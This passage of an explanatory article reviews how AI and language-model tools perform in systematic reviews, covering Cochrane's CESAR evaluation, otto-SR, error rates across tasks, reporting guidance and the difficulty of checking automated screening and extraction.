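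Gartlehner needed a standard because he leads CESAR, a Cochrane study of AI tools in about 15 review updates. Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* that the study compares the tools with the usual work of paired reviewers. The team can drop a weak tool or add a new one without restarting the study. It is also measuring how much errors change a review's conclusions, which Gartlehner says nobody had done before.

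CESAR's thresholds for recall come from the survey discussed in Potsdam. Gartlehner's slides, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, give two limits for screening. The team will drop a tool if its measured recall is below 80%, or if the upper end of the confidence interval is below 95%. For data extraction the limits are 90% and 98%. Gartlehner calls the higher limit a non-inferiority margin, but it is more lenient than the usual test, so staying in CESAR shows only that a tool is still promising. For example, a screening tool with a measured recall of 88% and an interval from 80% to 96% would stay in the study. It would fail a conventional test against the same 95% threshold, which would require the lower end of the interval to be above 95%.

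The study is more independent than a developer's own test, but not completely independent. Gartlehner discloses that RTI International, one of his employers, owns a stake in Nested Knowledge, which makes one of the first two tools in the study. He has no personal financial relationship with either company, and Cochrane and its AI methods group chose the tools.

ICASR and Cochrane have scheduled a joint symposium in Kraków for 7 December 2026, the day before this year's Colloquium opens. According to Cochrane, it will cover how to evaluate tools for tasks where evidence is still limited, and what different levels of automation mean for review methods. Participants will also compare the incentives of large technology companies with those of Cochrane. In 2015 the founders worried mostly about small research groups running out of money. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models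 for title-and-abstract screening* points out that reviewers can now use language models through commercial platforms that were not necessarily designed for reviews. The companies behind these platforms have more money than a university project, but they can change or withdraw a model during a review that depends on it.

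## How automated reviews have performed and who answers for them

### Two results from before language models

Software that only ranks studies leaves every decision to people. Dunn and Bourgeois had proposed watching trial registries for new evidence, and Surian, Bourgeois and Dunn (2021), in *The automation of relevant trial registration screening for systematic review updates*, tested a ranking program that could do this. For each of 1,089 published reviews, they gave the program the older 80% of the review's registered trials and had it look for the newer 20% among 163,501 completed trials on the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov. The program ranked each trial by how similar the wording of its registration was to that of the closest trial already in the review, giving more weight to rare words.

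For half of the reviews, a person reading down the list would have found every newer trial within the first 99 registrations. With a more elaborate method, which sorted the trials into clusters, the figure was 501. But even with the better method, a quarter of the reviews required reading 491 or more registrations, and a reviewer who has read 99 can't tell whether any relevant trials remain.

The researchers had matched trials to reviews automatically and missed some. When they checked the trials in ten other reviews by hand, the median fell to 13 and the worst case was 54. All ten reviews were about newly approved drugs, whose names may make their trials unusually easy to find. Surian and colleagues concluded that software could not yet assign new trials to reviews without manual work, and proposed a randomised trial of their method as the next step.

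In *A full systematic review was completed in 2 weeks using automation tools* (2020), Clark, Glasziou and colleagues used software for more of the process. They examined whether drinking more fluids prevents repeated urinary tract infections. Two clinician researchers, an information specialist and an epidemiologist finished the review in 12 calendar days and 61 person-hours. For comparison, Surian's team cites an average of 881 person-hours over 463 days.

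This was a single review of moderate size, with no comparison team. The reviewers were experienced and had set aside time to work on nothing else, so it is unclear how much of the time saved was due to the tools. Removing duplicates took 16 minutes. Data extraction was the longest task at 461 minutes, about an eighth of the total. Coiera and Liu cited the project when they wrote that automation had reduced the time for a review from 12 months to two weeks, but a single case is not enough to support that claim.

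### Language models on single tasks

Justin Clark, who led the two-week review, later examined how well language models do the same work. In *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis*, Clark, Barton and colleagues (2025) found 19 studies that compared generative AI with people. Most of the studies tested versions of ChatGPT, and a few tested Claude 2 or AI search engines.

| Task | Error | Range | Median |
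|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | Relevant studies missed | 68–96% | 91% |
| Screening | Relevant studies excluded | 0–29% | 10% |
| Screening | Irrelevant studies kept | 1–83% | 28% |
| Data extraction | Items wrong or missing | 4–31% | 14% |
| Risk of bias | Judgements wrong | 10–56% | 27% |

The paper's abstract swaps the two screening results, as the paper's figures for the individual studies show. The mistake matters because missing 28% of the relevant studies would be much worse than reading some irrelevant ones.

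Clark and colleagues advised against using these models for searching and recommended human oversight for the other tasks. The evidence for and against using the models was weak, since most of the 19 studies had a high or unclear risk of bias, often because the researchers already knew the right answers or had adjusted their prompts to improve the score. Three of the review's ten authors, including Clark, develop automation tools.

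### Otto-SR

In June 2025, Cao and colleagues (2025) reported a much more favourable result in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, which presented otto-SR, a system that uses language models to screen articles and extract data. Christian Cao, who led the project, was a medical student at the University of Toronto. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page for health librarians, the system used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for extraction.

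The screening test used 32,357 citations from five reviews. Otto-SR kept 96.7% of the relevant studies, while graduate-level researchers working in pairs kept 81.7%. Both excluded about 98% of the irrelevant ones. The extraction test used 4,495 data points from 495 studies. Otto-SR extracted 93.1% of the data points correctly, compared with 79.7% for human reviewers.

Cao's team then used the system to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, with 146,276 citations in total. They reported that this took two days and replaced about 12 years of one person's work. Otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review and found 114 eligible studies where the original authors had found 64. With the new data, the pooled result became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one. A small change in the data can make a borderline result gain or lose significance,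 so these three changes need not alter the advice to patients.

It is less clear how much otto-SR did alone. The preprint's original abstract described language models conducting reviews "autonomously" and with "superhuman performance". The revised abstract drops both phrases and the two-day figure, and adds a test of risk-of-bias assessment. It also states that two people reviewed every discrepancy and that people verified the system's output used in the meta-analyses. The two-day figure therefore probably covers only the time the software took, without the checking. However, Cao used the word "superhuman" and the two-day figure again in a conference abstract in May 2026.

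Clark was among the critics. In *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews* (2025), a Nature news story, he objected that otto-SR "only does two of the big tasks of a review". It didn't design the review, search for studies, analyse the data or write the report. He expected software to be able to add studies to existing reviews within a couple of years, but thought that producing a review from scratch was further off.

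### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the models and the prompts they were given. In one study that Clark's team reviewed, Claude 2 and ChatGPT extracted the same 160 items, and Claude 2 got 4% wrong while ChatGPT got 31% wrong. In another, ChatGPT kept 87% of the relevant articles and excluded 52% of the irrelevant ones. With a prompt that favoured recall, it kept 98% of the relevant articles but excluded only 17% of the irrelevant ones.

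*Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* (2026) compared three models on five reviews. When screening titles and abstracts, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had a recall of at least 90% on every review, while Qwen 2.5 ranged from 77% to 89%. All three models were old by the time the study appeared, as were those in otto-SR, so these figures are a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 can do.

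Accuracy also varied with the type of study. In Clark's review, language models judging the risk of bias had error rates of 10% to 15% for randomised trials, but 40% to 56% for observational studies, where researchers don't assign the treatment. Otto-SR's agreement scores, out of 1, were 0.98 for randomised trials, 0.95 for observational studies and 0.74 for studies of diagnostic tests. These scores are calculated differently from a simple error rate, so they don't show exactly how much better otto-SR was.

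The two papers also compared the machine with different groups of people. Most of the studies in Clark's review used expert reviewers' decisions as the gold standard, which a machine could at best match. Otto-SR's developers instead asked other researchers to repeat the screening, then compared their decisions and the machine's with those of the original reviewers. A machine looks better when it is compared with less expert people. In one of Clark's 19 studies, non-experts kept only 62% of the relevant articles, while ChatGPT kept 95%, although it also kept 35% of the irrelevant ones.

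The pairs of human reviewers in the otto-SR test missed 18% of the relevant studies. An earlier trial by Gartlehner's team estimated that one person screening abstracts alone misses about 13%. The two tests used different reviews, but the gap suggests that otto-SR may have been compared with weak reviewers.

How well AI searches perform depends on whether researchers count the missing studies or measure their effect on the results. In the main case study of *Use of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Platforms to Support Searches in Evidence Synthesis Studies* (2026), pooling only the studies that AI platforms had found gave results similar to those of the original review. This is compatible with Clark's finding that AI searches miss most studies, because the missing ones may have been too small to change the result.

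A more general problem is that researchers often test a model on reviews whose answers are already public. The model may have encountered those answers in its training data, or the researchers may have adjusted the prompt until it reproduced them. *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, 2026) covers 229 studies containing 440 such tests. In 99.8% of the tests, the researchers didn't report locking the test set before they refined their prompts. Some may have done so without mentioning it, and Lai's team rated 60.6% of its assessments of study quality as low risk. Cao co-authored the paper, so the call for better safeguards doesn't come only from opponents of automation.

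*Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* (2025) describes prompts that researchers repeatedly revised for a living systematic review. The final version found every study that the review eventually included while cutting screening by about 80%. A reviewer on another topic would need to know how the prompts perform on articles not used in the revisions.

Cochrane's CESAR study should avoid some of these problems because it tests tools during real updates, before anyone knows the full answer. It covers semi-automated and fully automated methods, according to slides published by the US National Academies. KnowledgeSpeak, a publishing news service, reported that Cochrane aimed to complete the study in the second half of 2026 and then write up the results.

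### Coiera and Liu's warnings about clinical AI

Coiera and Liu welcomed automated reviews in their 2022 paper, but they also gave several warnings about AI in clinical care. These warnings concerned systems that help doctors diagnose or treat patients, so applying them to review software is an inference, though evidence on language models gives it some support.

Researchers rarely repeat each other's studies of clinical decision support. Across 28 journals, only 3 in every 1,000 papers on the subject were replications, and half of those failed to reproduce the original finding. Otto-SR's tests are also hard for outsiders to repeat because, according to UBC Wiki, the system was still unreleased in 2026.

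Coiera and Liu also found few reports of harm. Of 17 studies of healthcare chatbots, only one reported effects on patient safety. The harm from a systematic review would come later, when a doctor or guideline writer relied on a wrong conclusion, so counting missed articles doesn't measure it.

A third warning was that AI may perform worse in a new setting. One program for reading thyroid ultrasound scans detected 92% of cancers in its original setting but 84% in other hospitals. Coiera and Liu therefore suggested separating "on-label" uses, which are supported by good evidence, from "off-label" ones, as doctors do with drugs. The risk-of-bias results in Clark's review suggest a similar distinction for review tools, so that good results on randomised trials would not justify using the same model on observational studies.

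They ranked automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it, high among the risks to patients. A reviewer could make the same mistake when an AI tool gives a plausible reason for excluding an article. That would weaken the human oversight that most guidance on automated reviews relies on to catch errors.

### What authors must answer for

The main guidance is a joint statement from Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which all publish evidence reviews. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) makes authors responsible for their whole review, including the decision to use AI and its effects on the findings.

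The statement supports RAISE, a set of recommendations on the responsible use of AI in evidence synthesis. RAISE has separate advice for authors, software developers, publishers and others. Nine of the statement's 13 authors also helped write RAISE, so the statement isn't an independent assessment of it.

Suppose the team behind the sore throat review wanted a language model to screen articles for their next update. In the protocol, they would have to name the model, its version and its purpose, and explain why the evidence for it applies to their question. If they were unsure, they might need to test it first, perhaps on the 29 trials they already know about. In the finished review, they would have to report the tool's limitations and declare any interest they had in it. They wouldn't usually have to mention AI that only corrected their spelling.

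Flemyng and colleagues ask developers to publish their test results and explain how their tools work, but can't force them to. Cochrane has more influence when it chooses tools itself. It reports in *How did Cochrane select AI tools to evaluate in our platform study?* that it removed two candidates because they had no publicly available evaluations.

In October 2025, a Cochrane journal published a paper by Nested Knowledge about the company's own tool. The journal had invited the paper, and the authors had disclosed their equity in the company. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Disappointed’: Cochrane journal asked researchers to publish article, then retracted it*, the journal retracted the paper a few months later because of these conflicts of interest.

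Farhad Shokraneh, who researches systematic reviews, complained in The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool* that RAISE tells people what to do but not how. Cochrane has since pointed authors to March 2026 guidance on different kinds of tools and the stages at which reviewers use them.

The joint statement requires human oversight but doesn't require a person to check every decision. Cochrane's group on rapid reviews, which are quicker and less thorough than full ones, is stricter. In *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews* (2025), it tells authors not to let AI fully automate any step, which would rule out level 4 automation.

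Neither rule fits easily with the 2013 proposal that a doctor could run a stored protocol and get an immediate answer. The joint statement holds a review's authors responsible, but the people who wrote the protocol might never see the result, and the doctor who saw it might not be able to judge how the software had produced it.

### Whether people can check the work

Checking what a screening tool keeps is much easier than checking what it excludes. If a search returns 6,000 citations, 60 of them relevant, a tool as accurate as otto-SR would keep 58 of the relevant ones and about 125 irrelevant ones. A person reading one abstract a minute could check those 183 in about three hours, but would need 100 hours to read all 6,000.

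But the two missed studies would be among the other 5,817 citations. If the reviewer spent another eight hours reading a random 500 of them, the chance of finding at least one of the two would be about one in six. Following the references in the included articles might work better because it doesn't depend on the tool's decisions.

The joint statement suggests a safer use, in which AI acts as a second reviewer when a rapid review has only one person screening. That person still reads all 6,000 abstracts, so the tool saves only a second reviewer's time. If the person misses 13% of the relevant studies and the tool misses 3.3%, and their mistakes are unrelated, both would miss only about 0.4%. The real figure would probably be higher because a vague abstract can mislead them both.

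Extracted data are easier to check if the tool shows where each number came from. The company Elicit links every item to a passage, table or figure in the source. It also reports a randomised trial in which 1.0% of its tool's data points were invented, a rate that matched that of experienced reviewers. This is the company's own account, and invented data are only one kind of error. In the olmesartan trial, a reviewer could use the link to confirm the percentage but would still have to notice the mismatch in patient numbers.

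Automation bias could make such mistakes harder to catch. At otto-SR's accuracy, about 14 of every 15 data points would be right, and a reviewer who has confirmed many correct figures in a row may pay less attention. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* (2026) warns that extraction errors can pass unnoticed into the pooled result.

Some researchers now use AI to check AI. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* (2026), a review of how AI analyses plaque in heart arteries, used an AI agent to screen the titles of 1,415 records. A second agent session rescreened the 1,280 records the first had not selected and flagged 125 of them. A third assessed those 125 and a random 50 of the rest, without seeing the second's decisions. This kind of checking takes little human time, but the second and third sessions both used Claude Opus 5.5, so they may have made the same mistakes.

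Few studies have measured how much time automation saves once people have checked and corrected the output. Leak-Smith, in *AI-assisted vs human-only evidence review*, describes an exercise in which a rapid review with AI took 23% less time than one without it, but was less fluent and needed more revisions. Harasgama and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis*, found only one randomised trial among 222 articles on AI tools. Only nine articles reported time or workload, and they used work saved over sampling, which leaves out the time people spend checking the tool.
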